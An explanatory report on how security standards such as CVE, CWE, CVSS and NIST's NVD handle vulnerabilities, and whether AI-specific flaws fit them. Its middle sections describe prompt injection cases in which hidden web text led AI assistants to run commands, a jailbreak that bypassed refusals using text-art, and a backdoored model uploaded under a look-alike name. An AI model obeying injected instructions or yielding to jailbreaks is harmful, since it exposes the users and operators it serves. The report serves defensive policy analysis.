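# Adding AI-specific vulnerabilities to security standards and risk-management frameworks: obstacles and precedents

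## How are security flaws named, classified and managed today?

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some let outsiders read, change or disable things the owner meant to protect. Software makers, buyers and defenders deal with these flaws using shared public lists and rules. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a vulnerability's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, adds scores, product names and weakness types to CVE records. Companies and public agencies then decide what to fix, and how soon, under a risk-management framework,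 a document that explains how to find, rank, treat and monitor risks.

This system developed around code that people write line by line, but AI models have brought different kinds of flaws. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that a language model then follows (prompt injection), word a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak), or tamper with the data a model learns from (poisoning). Standards bodies, software makers and governments are working out how far the existing lists can cover such flaws and what would have to change. Understanding this debate requires knowing how the system handles an ordinary flaw, and one from December 2025 has an unusually full public record.

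### An ordinary flaw, from report to patch

React is a free software library, created by Meta, that many websites use to build their pages. One of its features, React Server Components, runs part of a page's code on the website's server. The browser sends the server a message, and React converts the message into a function call, a step called deserialisation. Some versions did this without checking the content safely, so an attacker with no account could send a specially built message and run their own commands on the server.

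Lachlan Davidson discovered the flaw and reported it privately on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the React Team's *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day. By 1 December the developers had a fix and were checking it with hosting companies and related projects. On 3 December they published the fix and announced the flaw together. Security teams call this practice coordinated disclosure. The finder tells those who can repair the flaw, and the two sides agree when to tell everyone else. The practice rests largely on custom, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) do not require any particular disclosure policy.

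By the time of the announcement, the flaw had an identifier, CVE-2025-55182, and it soon acquired a nickname, React2Shell. The CVE Program authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign most identifiers, each within a stated scope. CNAs include software makers, open-source foundations, researchers, national incident-response teams and bug bounty firms. The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Here that was Meta. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), a public copy of the record, Meta had reserved the number in August, months before Davidson's report, and assigned it to this flaw on 2 December.

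A CNA must also publish a record for the number within 72 hours of disclosing the vulnerability. The record must include at least one product that is or may be affected, the type or cause of the flaw, a description and a public reference. Each flaw should have only one number, so duplicates have to be rejected. For example, Next.js, a popular web framework that includes the same React code, had its own identifier for the flaw, CVE-2025-66478, which is now marked "rejected".

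Meta gave the flaw's type as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data". MITRE, the US non-profit organisation that maintains both CVE and CWE, built the CWE list from real cases. According to MITRE's *History*, its staff sorted more than 1,500 examples of vulnerabilities into 290 types in 2005, and the first CWE list followed in 2006. Some entries are very abstract, while others apply to only one programming language. Each one has a description, the usual consequences and possible remedies, so a developer who looks up CWE-502 can learn to avoid the mistake in a program unrelated to React.

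Meta also supplied the severity score. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the scoring system, CVSS. In version 3.1, the scorer picks a value for each of eight properties. Meta recorded that an attacker could exploit React2Shell over a network, with little difficulty, and without an account or any action by a user. It also recorded that the effects could spread beyond the vulnerable component, with high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The CVSS formula gives those values a score of 10.0, the maximum. The score would be the same for a bank's server and a hobbyist's. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed their own machines are and what a break-in would cost the business.

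The NVD had the record about half an hour after Meta published it. NIST's staff do no testing of their own but "enrich" the record from public material, following the steps in NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. They tag the references, assign a CWE type, add a CVSS score if nobody has yet done so, and list the affected products in a format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which gives every product and version a standard name that a machine can match. Meta had listed three React packages. NIST added the affected ranges of Next.js, for example every version from 15.0.0 up to but not including 15.0.5. This mattered because many companies would know their website as a Next.js site without ever having chosen those React packages themselves.

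Few organisations read CVE records one by one. They run scanners, which list the software on their machines and compare it with known vulnerable versions, or probe directly for the flaw. Some scanning programmes rely on the NVD's product names to make the comparison, while others do their own research. Tenable, which has an interest in saying so as a scanner vendor, says its checks do not depend on the NVD. React2Shell also required a good deal of manual work. In *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, Bangladesh's government response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, advised developers to search their source code, build images and dependency lists for the React packages.

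Attackers began scanning for React2Shell and attempting break-ins within hours of its disclosure, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. On 5 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It gave federal civilian agencies until 12 December to apply the maker's remedy or, failing that, stop using the product. Some deadlines are much shorter. CISA listed two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access product on a Friday in October 2026 and set the following Monday as the deadline for one of them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). Of ten flaws that it listed on 25 November, eight had to be addressed within three days,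 according to the news site Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026).

Private companies can usually treat these dates as advice and decide under their own risk framework, commonly NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. Under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, an organisation scans regularly for vulnerabilities and installs security updates within a period it sets itself. A team dealing with React2Shell would ask whether its applications were affected (those whose React code used no server were safe), whether the internet could reach them, and what data a successful attacker would get. The answers could reasonably lead two organisations to act on different days despite the same alert and the same severity score of 10.0. For teams that could not update immediately, the Bangladeshi team recommended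 a web firewall with a rule against this attack and restricted access to the vulnerable functions. Some companies had to wait for others to act, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) warned that any third-party product containing the affected packages might inherit the flaw.

### Weakness, vulnerability and attack

The terms weakness, vulnerability and attack are easy to confuse, and React2Shell shows the difference. The weakness is the general mistake of converting data from an untrusted source into program objects without proper checks, which is not specific to any product. The vulnerability is the instance of that mistake in React 19.0, 19.1.0, 19.1.1 and 19.2.0, which users could remove by updating to a repaired version. An attack is a use of that vulnerability, such as sending the crafted message to a particular company's server and defacing its website. MITRE keeps a separate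 list, CAPEC, of the methods that attackers commonly use.

Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and attacks do not correspond one to one. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* notes that one weakness can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities. Several attackers can also exploit one vulnerability at once. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's response team JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which different groups broke into the same victim within a short time. An attack can also require several vulnerabilities, as in the Ivanti case, where the intruders chained three.

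Better design and training reduce weaknesses, and patches close vulnerabilities, but neither removes an intruder who is already inside. CISA's order on Ivanti therefore required agencies to look for signs of a break-in as well as fix the flaw.

### Who runs the parts, and what depends on what

No single body owns the whole system, although one government pays for much of it.

| Part | Who runs it | Who pays | What it needs from elsewhere |
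|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | MITRE, with a board and the CNAs | CISA; CNAs cover their own work | Reports from finders and makers |
| CWE | MITRE, with a board and volunteers | CISA | Examples of real vulnerabilities |
| CVSS | FIRST | FIRST's members and sponsors | Technical facts about each vulnerability |
| NVD | NIST | US federal budget | CVE records, the CWE list, CVSS |
| KEV | CISA | US federal budget | CVE identifiers, evidence of attacks |
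| Risk frameworks | NIST, ISO and others write them; each organisation applies its own | Public budgets, sales of standards, the organisations themselves | Scanner alerts, scores, knowledge of one's own systems |

The reliance on one funder caused a scare in April 2025, when CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE reached its end date and the agency extended it for 11 months at the last moment, as The Record reported. The two have since renegotiated the contract. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget, but in its public statement CISA describes the programme only as "fully funded".

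For AI, the most important dependence is on the CVE identifier. NIST enriches only flaws on the CVE List, CISA's catalogue consists of CVE entries, and scanners commonly report findings by CVE number. If no CNA assigns a flaw an identifier, it tends to get no standard score, product match or deadline, however dangerous it is, and defenders have to learn about it some other way.

An identifier does not guarantee a complete record. NIST (2026) announced in April that it now enriches only the records it considers most important, because it cannot keep up with the number of records. CISA fills some of the gaps by adding weakness types, scores or product names that the CNA left out, without overwriting what the CNA wrote. The quality of a record therefore depends largely on the organisation that first wrote it, which is often the company whose product has the flaw.

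### Models, weights, prompts and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training and only to a small extent from rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are close enough to what its developers want. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights or more. Developers usually can't find and replace the weights that cause a flaw, as React's developers could with their faulty code.

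A prompt is the input that a model receives when someone uses it. Besides the user's question, it often includes instructions from the company that runs the service, and the software around the model may add documents, emails or web pages. An AI agent is a model connected by software to tools that let it search files, send messages or run commands, often over many steps without a person approving each one. These tools make prompt injection more dangerous, because a hidden instruction that would only make a chatbot give a silly answer might make an agent forward somebody's mailbox.

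An AI-specific flaw arises from a trained model's behaviour or from its training. AI products also contain plenty of ordinary code with ordinary flaws. In November 2026, CISA listed a path-traversal flaw in MONAI Label, an AI-assisted tool for annotating medical images. Attackers could abuse the way the tool handled file paths to run code on the server. The flaw went through the usual process for software flaws and received a CVSS score of 9.8.

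The phrase "AI vulnerabilities" is also used, confusingly, for flaws that AI tools find in other software. If a model discovers a memory error in a router, the flaw is in the router, and a CNA can name, classify and score it exactly as if a person had found it. These discoveries affect AI-specific flaws mainly because each one that receives an identifier takes time from the CNAs and government analysts who would also have to deal with flaws in the models themselves. The number of CVEs disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi.

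## Which flaws in AI products are specific to AI?

The flaw in MONAI Label was an ordinary bug in an AI tool, and most CVE records about AI describe bugs of this kind. Other reports concern models or training data that somebody altered before they reached the user. The rest concern the model's own behaviour, which can go wrong even when all the code around it works as intended.

### Ordinary bugs in AI software

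Companies need supporting software to store and load their models, feed them data and pass on their answers. BentoML, an open-source tool for packaging models and serving them to users, had a flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-27520) that Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) lists as unsafe deserialisation leading to remote code execution. The same type of mistake caused React2Shell, and the BentoML flaw does not involve the model.

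Attackers can also exploit model files. A saved model is mostly a long list of weights, but some file formats can contain code that the computer runs when it opens the file, so loading a stranger's model may run the stranger's code. Software can also mishandle a model before opening it. In the flaw nicknamed Probllama (CVE-2024-37032), a program for managing language models did not check the format of an identifier it received from an outside model store. A malicious store could use that identifier to reach files outside the model folder.

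The existing lists already cover such bugs well. CWE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* collects weakness types found in AI products, including unsafe deserialisation, path traversal, command injection and missing authorisation, all of which predate today's chatbots. According to the entry's notes, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software.

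### Tampered models and data

Most organisations download a large model and adapt it with their own data instead of training one from scratch. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of NIST's reference on attacks against AI, that relying on other people's models makes organisations more vulnerable to attackers who manipulate training data or insert hidden functions into a model's components.

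In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used an open language model, GPT-J-6B, to demonstrate the problem. It edited the weights so that the model gave a false answer about who first walked on the moon but otherwise behaved much as before. It then uploaded the edited model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the real developer's.

The altered model was delivered through an ordinary supply-chain flaw. Software makers have dealt with look-alike packages for years and can sign their files so that users know where they came from. But a signature shows only who published the weights. The false answer was specific to AI because it came from the weights themselves, so a scan for malicious code would have found nothing.

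*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) collected 312,868 developer discussions of security in AI projects and concluded that problems with models and data often lack a concrete solution. This total does not show how many CVE records are missing, because a discussion is not a confirmed flaw and many threads probably concern the same few problems.

### Flaws in a model's behaviour

Vassilev and colleagues catalogue only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary security lists. They treat predictive AI, which sorts or scores things (like a spam filter), separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. Five types of flaw matter most here.

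**Adversarial examples** are inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. A classifier learns whatever patterns in its training data best predict the right label. One explanation for the flaw is that some of these patterns mean nothing to a person, so changing them can flip the label while the picture looks the same. Researchers have made a vision system misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Real attackers often use simpler methods. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

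**Poisoning** happens during training, when an attacker adds or changes some of the examples the model learns from, or alters the weights directly. Tampering with the examples works because training adjusts the weights to fit whatever data it gets. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, while targeted poisoning changes its answers to only a few inputs. To create a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in the training examples that the model learns to associate with a particular wrong answer. The model behaves normally until an input contains the pattern, so tests on clean data tend to miss the backdoor. Researchers demonstrated poisoning against systems for detecting computer worms in 2006 and against spam filters in 2008.

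**Prompt injection** is possible because a language model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of text, whoever wrote each part. Developers train the model to follow instructions, but nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts have authority. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, places the weakness in the product that builds the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model, from indirect ones, in which the attacker's text is in material the model reads for someone else.

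MoviePilot, a program for managing a media library, had an indirect prompt injection flaw that became public in October 2026. Attackers could hide instructions in web pages or download listings that its AI assistant read, and the assistant could run commands on the owner's computer. Obeying the hidden text was a flaw in the model's behaviour, but the damage depended on an ordinary design decision to let the assistant run commands without an effective check. Fluency Security lists three similar cases from 2024, in the AI tools LangChain, Vanna.AI and PandasAI, where an injected prompt led to a database attack or let the attacker run code. An analyst could reasonably classify any of these flaws as prompt injection or as the older type of flaw that the injection led to.

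In **jailbreaks**, the attacker is usually the user. Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests largely through examples and feedback, which leaves much of the underlying knowledge in the weights. The model may still answer a request that looks unlike anything in that training. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot withheld harmful information when a forbidden term appeared in plain English but provided it when the same request showed the term as a picture made of text characters. For generative AI, they add misuse to the usual headings of availability, integrity and privacy. Misuse fits poorly into the CVE system, where a flaw is expected to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. A chatbot that explains something dangerous may harm none of these.

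**Extraction** attacks use a model's answers to learn about its training data or the model itself. Models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes recover a passage from it or work out whether a particular person's record was in it. Answers also depend on the model's weights, so a large number of them can reveal enough to help somebody imitate the model. Many of these attacks require only the ability to ask questions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that encrypting the data during training does not prevent them, since the finished model still has to answer. Copying the weights from a company's server also steals the model, but that is an ordinary break-in.

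### Why these flaws are hard to catalogue

React2Shell was easy to record because the faulty code was in four known versions of React, which defenders could check for. Flaws in a model's behaviour can rarely be tied to something so specific. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between AI security and established vulnerability disclosure, argues that cybersecurity reporting is inadequate for AI and that existing schemes for reporting other AI problems are inadequate for security.

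One difficulty is that chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A developer who tries a reported attack once and sees it fail therefore cannot rule it out, and a single success by the finder shows little about how often it works. Even an attack with a low success rate can be serious. If each attempt independently has a 3 per cent chance of working, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A useful record would have to state the success rate and how the finder measured it, and someone would have to decide what rate is high enough to count as a vulnerability.

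The behaviour is also learned, so there is no faulty line of code to identify. The workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that retraining a model to remove a vulnerability may make it worse at ordinary tasks. Developers also cannot easily show that the retraining worked. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often relies on, and that many published defences failed against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. One group of researchers got around 13 such defences. The familiar entry "affected before version 5, fixed in version 5" may therefore be false for a model, even when version 5 resists the reported attack.

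Different models can share a flaw without sharing any component. Thousands of websites were open to React2Shell because they contained the same code. But an attacker can train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them to fool another company's model without seeing inside it. This works partly because separately trained models often draw similar boundaries between classes. A CNA then has to choose between one identifier for a technique that affects many unrelated products and a separate identifier for each model. The number of possible inputs complicates the choice further. If a slightly different sticker also fools the road-sign system, it is unclear whether that is a second vulnerability. The 2023 workshop report acknowledges that adversarial examples make it harder to define individual vulnerabilities.

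Finally, it is hard to separate the flaw from the product's purpose. An assistant that summarises emails has to read hostile ones too, and it is useful because it acts on what people write in ordinary language. A model that can explain a disease to a nurse has knowledge that somebody else could misuse. Companies can therefore describe a reported problem as a normal consequence of a feature. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' bug bounty and disclosure policies, takes its title from a remark to that effect.

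Despite these difficulties, AI flaws overlap with other vulnerabilities. The 2023 workshop report does not regard vulnerabilities in deep learning models as different in kind from others, and older machine-learning systems had many of the same problems. CWE's maintainers similarly argue that a weakness is insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. According to CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, they still find it hard to separate AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them because so much research describes what the attacker does. "Prompt injection", for example, names an attacker's action, but people commonly use it for the flaw as well.

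### How many CVE records concern AI?

The broadest academic count is in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025. Maugeri built a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. One part of the system proposed a classification and another criticised it. Each record was labelled "non-AI", "AI supply chain" or "adversarial AI". "AI supply chain" meant traditional vulnerabilities in the software and components used to build AI, so it includes bugs like the one in BentoML as well as supply-chain problems in the narrower sense above. "Adversarial AI" meant attacks on the AI itself, which the system then matched to the types in the NIST reference.

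About 1.57 per cent of the records, or roughly 2,000, were related to AI. Two-thirds of these (about 1,340, or 1.05 per cent of all records) were in the supply-chain category and described traditional vulnerabilities. The other third (about 670, or 0.52 per cent of all records) were in the adversarial category. The number of adversarial records began to grow in 2024, but coverage was uneven, with few records for several types in the NIST reference.

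These figures are best read as estimates because the adversarial category is so small. If the system had wrongly flagged one in 200 of the roughly 126,000 non-AI records as adversarial, it would have produced about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole category contains. It probably also missed some adversarial records, because CVE descriptions are often short and may not mention a model. Maugeri recommends adding the full security advisories and related CWE entries, and using more advanced language models.

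Security companies have produced very different totals for AI-related vulnerabilities. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites Trend Micro's count of AI-related CVE records for 2025 alone. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers the records its analysts track across 50 AI vendors. Fluency Security tried to include only flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations. The separate AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), described in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), assigns its own identifiers to contributors' submissions.

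| Count | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | CVE records from 2021 to 2025 that AI agents judged to concern AI | About 2,000, of which about 670 adversarial |
| Trend Micro, in Black Kite | "AI-related" CVE records in 2025 | More than 2,100 |
| Expel | CVE records across 50 AI vendors | More than 1,250 |
| Fluency Security | CVE records on AI frameworks and their implementations | 4 in 2024, 13 in part of 2025 |
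| CWE | CVE records filed under CWE-1427, as of 17 November 2026 | 29 |
| AVID, in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* | Vulnerabilities submitted by contributors | 40 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Trend Micro found more AI-related records in one year than Maugeri did in about five, so the two must have used different definitions. Fluency Security criticises Wallarm for reaching a count of more than 400 for 2024 by including almost anything connected to a programming interface. But Fluency Security's own count of 13 for 2025 includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting computer motherboards that has little to do with AI despite its name. Only three of the 13 involved prompt injection. All these companies sell security services, so a striking number, whether high or low, has some marketing value for them.

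The CWE-1427 figure looks more objective because it comes from the records' own labels. One public database listed 19 such records on 15 October 2026 and another listed 29 on 17 November, though differences between the databases may explain part of the rise. However, it is not always obvious which label a CNA should choose. According to CWE's guidance, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause and so belong under another entry. The MoviePilot record, a clear case of indirect injection, is labelled CWE-1427 but has "command injection" in its title. Another CNA might well have labelled it as command injection, the older type, and a search for CWE-1427 would then have missed it.

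Recent records under this entry also describe products that are built around models and have versions their makers can repair. For example, GitLab published a record in October 2026 for a flaw that could let one user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other people's names. According to CWE's listing, the record gives the affected versions and the ones to install instead. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, customers have no fixed version to install, and the developer can change the model without telling anyone.

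Low counts are therefore weak evidence that these flaws are rare. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 research papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, while Maugeri found about 670 adversarial records over a slightly longer period. Papers are not vulnerabilities, and many of the attacks worked only in laboratories, but researchers clearly know many techniques. Ben Edwards of the security firm Empirical Security pointed out at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July that a finding becomes a CVE record only after somebody reports it and people review it. His colleague Jerry Gamblin added that the list grows partly because more organisations now report flaws, so a rise in AI records could reflect more reporting as easily as more flaws. Counts also depend heavily on people's attention. AVID has 13 public vulnerability entries for 2022, 27 for 2023 and none for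 the years since, when companies began connecting language models to email, code and payment systems.

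## How did new kinds of software flaw enter the standards?

When MITRE started the CVE list in 1999, security companies had no common names for flaws they all knew about. The programme has since added several kinds of flaw that its founders postponed or never considered, usually years after somebody first described them.

### One flaw, three names

In the 1990s each maker of security tools kept its own database of flaws. MITRE used several of these tools on its network and wanted to combine their results. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) gave the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The flaw let attackers in if they could guess a certain identifier. One company listed it as "nfs-guess" and another as "NFS file handle guessing check". The response team CERT covered it, along with other flaws, in an advisory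 titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read all three descriptions to find out that they covered the same flaw. It was also hard to know how many NFS flaws existed, since one database had 20 NFS entries and another had 4.

Matching the databases in pairs would soon have become unmanageable. Ten databases form 45 pairs, and each pair would need its own table of equivalents to maintain. If all ten refer to one shared list, ten tables are enough.

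Mann and Christey proposed a plain list with a name and short description for each flaw, because MITRE needed its tools to work together at once. Other researchers were trying to devise a full classification but had not agreed on one. Mann and Christey pointed to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table. They accepted that some of the first names would be wrong and need revising.

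By late April 1999 MITRE had a draft of 663 entries, compiled from security tools, public databases and a hacker site. An Editorial Board of toolmakers, academics and other specialists then voted on them, starting with the cases that most people would accept. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey et al., 1999) describes how hard the Board found it to define "vulnerability". Many organisations saw nothing wrong with running "finger", a service that gives out information about a computer's users, while others might consider it a severe violation of their security policy. The Board made progress by using the term "exposures" for such conditions, which are not vulnerabilities in themselves but can help an attacker. As a result, the "Common Vulnerability Enumeration" proposed in January became "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures" (CVE).

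The Board also arranged for each newly reported flaw to get a provisional number, beginning with CAN for "candidate", so that people could refer to it while the members discussed and voted. MITRE opened the list to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, fewer than half of those in the draft.

Security companies immediately announced products compatible with CVE, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). Some of their staff were more reserved on a mailing list in October 1999. Marcus Ranum of Network Flight Recorder thought CVE was a good start but too basic. Rewriting his team's alerts would have meant adding more than 500 entries to CVE, and he did not expect to have them do it unless there was huge demand. Doty (1999), in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, did not expect CVE to replace his employer's database soon, because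 CVE entries left out details such as the operating system and customers could not sort them by type or risk. But his employer, Internet Security Systems, was already making its scanner searchable by CVE name. Royds, writing from a Canadian government address, complained in the same discussion that the Board included no users.

These companies could join easily, since they only had to add a CVE name to each existing entry and could leave the rest of their databases unchanged. But the shared list also let customers compare tools, which was awkward for the companies. When Baker and colleagues used the draft list to compare two tools, one covered 30 per cent of the entries and the other 41 per cent. By the programme's 25th anniversary, more than 400 CNAs in 40 countries were producing records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*.

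### From vulnerabilities to weaknesses

The classification that Mann and Christey had put off eventually grew out of the CVE list. MITRE's CVE staff had sorted vulnerabilities into rough groups from the beginning. These were good enough for running the list, but companies that sold tools for finding mistakes in source code needed finer groups to describe exactly what each tool could find. In 2005 MITRE reworked the groups for a NIST software assurance project sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. Once the project's participants had agreed on definitions, the reworked groups became the first CWE list. MITRE also drew on classifications that companies and authors had already published.

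MITRE had spent six years naming individual flaws, so it could base its types of flaw on a large stock of real examples. Types invented beforehand might have fitted the evidence less well. MITRE added content on mobile applications in 2014 and on hardware in 2020, by which time processor flaws such as Meltdown and Spectre had become a serious concern.

### SQL injection and prompt injection

Individual flaws of a new kind can enter the CVE list before that kind of flaw has a standard name. This happened with SQL injection, the closest precedent for prompt injection.

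Many websites store information in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A page that looks up phone numbers might add whatever the visitor types to the end of a command, so that typing 5551212 produces `SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212`. If the visitor types a number followed by a second command, the database may run both, because it receives a single piece of text with nothing marking which part came from the visitor.

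rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, described the trick in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, without calling it SQL injection. Damele (2009) identifies the author as Jeff Forristal. By his account, a colleague told Microsoft, whose database they had tested, and the company replied that this was not a problem. That is only one side of the exchange, but the reply makes some sense if one considers the database alone, because Microsoft had designed it to accept several commands at once. The mistake was in web pages that passed on visitors' text unchecked. AI companies sometimes answer reports about their models in much the same way.

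In May 1999 rain.forest.puppy and Matthew Astley warned that commands hidden in a database query could give an attacker full control of some Windows web servers. Aithal quoted their advisory on the mailing list Bugtraq. Early in 2000 rain.forest.puppy changed one word in the web address of a discussion forum, and the error message showed him the database query behind the page. The forum program, WWWThreads, received one of the earliest CVE records for this kind of flaw, CVE-2000-0125. The record described the program's failure to clean up data before putting it into SQL queries, but did not use the term "SQL injection".

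SQL injection got its own entry, CWE-89, in the first CWE drafts of 2006, more than seven years after the Phrack article. People could record vulnerable products before then, but developers had no standard description of the mistake to look up, and many did not know about it. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, a 2001 paper for the Black Hat security conference, Litchfield blamed how common the flaw was on a lack of understanding or "complete ignorance" of the problem.

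The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022. In both attacks, a program joins its own instructions to untrusted text and passes the result to a database or language model that can mistake the text for instructions. The injected command then runs with the program's permissions, which might cover a company's customer records or an AI agent's tools. The official names of the CWE entries for SQL injection (CWE-89) and prompt injection (CWE-1427) both begin with "Improper Neutralization".

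The comparison does not hold for the remedy. In his 1998 article, rain.forest.puppy already recommended passing visitors' input to the database as parameters. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it, and the database works out the command's structure before anything fills the gap. It then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value. The gap normally cannot hold the name of a table, which is what rain.forest.puppy had changed in the forum's address, so developers have to check those names against a list of permitted ones. These rules are still simple enough to follow every time, and a scanner can look for code that breaks them.

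Language models have no equivalent way to fully separate instructions from data, because marks that show who wrote each part of a prompt work only as well as the model has learned to follow them. Filtering is also much harder, because almost any sentence in any language might work as an instruction to a model, whereas only a short list of characters and words has special meaning in SQL. Developers can limit the damage by giving an agent fewer tools or requiring a person to approve its actions, but the model can still mistake hostile text for instructions.

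Even a flaw with a reliable fix can last a long time. SQL injection still ranks near the top of MITRE's yearly list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, decades after rain.forest.puppy explained how to prevent it.

### Hosted services, default settings and old cryptography

CVE began with software that customers installed and could patch. Earlier versions of its rules generally reserved identifiers for products that customers controlled, which excluded flaws that existed only on a cloud provider's own servers. The reasoning was that once the provider had repaired its servers, customers had nothing to install, so a record would only give them more to read. However, customers might still need to know that strangers could have seen their data.

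The rules that took effect in August 2024 forbid CNAs from refusing an identifier solely because of the type of technology, such as cloud services. The CVE Program also requires a tag on any record whose products exist only as fully hosted services, so that security teams can tell these records from the ones that call for a patch. CNAs should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do, and Google Cloud followed that November. Companies still have considerable discretion, because outsiders may never learn of a flaw that a provider finds and repairs privately.

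Insecure settings were a problem from the start. Baker and colleagues reported that the 1999 Board had no useful vocabulary for them and that there were too many to list individually. For example, dozens or even hundreds of well-known accounts had no password by default. It was also unclear who was at fault, since an administrator can make a safe product unsafe by changing a setting.

By 2024 the CVE Program's rules had one line on defaults, which said that CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The version that took effect in August 2026 expanded this into detailed rules, numbered 4.1.3. A CNA should now recognise a vulnerability if a default setting allows direct exploitation or leads to security behaviour that users would not expect from the documentation. It may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently well documented. Well-documented changes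 made by an authorised user should not count as vulnerabilities. For example, a camera that leaves the factory with an open administration page would normally qualify, but not if its owner had opened the page by following the manual. The programme warns that these decisions are complicated and may attract more disputes than others. If a maker changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that there was one.

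A product can also become insecure without anyone changing it. The MD5 algorithm, published in 1992, turns any file into a short fingerprint. People relied on it because nobody could produce two different files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision. Researchers did so in 2004. In December 2008 another team used MD5 collisions, and about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, to forge the credentials of an authority that web browsers trusted to vouch for websites. The CVE record for MD5's weakness, CVE-2004-2761, appeared the following month, more than four years after the first collisions.

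Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as new vulnerabilities. The CVE Program cites the MD5 record as an example of advances in computing power, although better mathematics weakened MD5 at least as much as faster machines did. The rule also covers changes in attitude, so a CNA may now treat sending data unencrypted, which was once normal, as a vulnerability. Because the rule is optional, each CNA decides when to apply it, and CNAs could easily treat two products with the same outdated method differently.

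### A flaw in a shared specification

When many products depend on the same faulty design, as with MD5, it is not obvious how many identifiers to assign. Products that share vulnerable code should get one identifier between them, while products that merely contain similar mistakes should normally each get their own. Flaws in specifications are harder to classify, because companies following the same document can write separate code with the same flaw.

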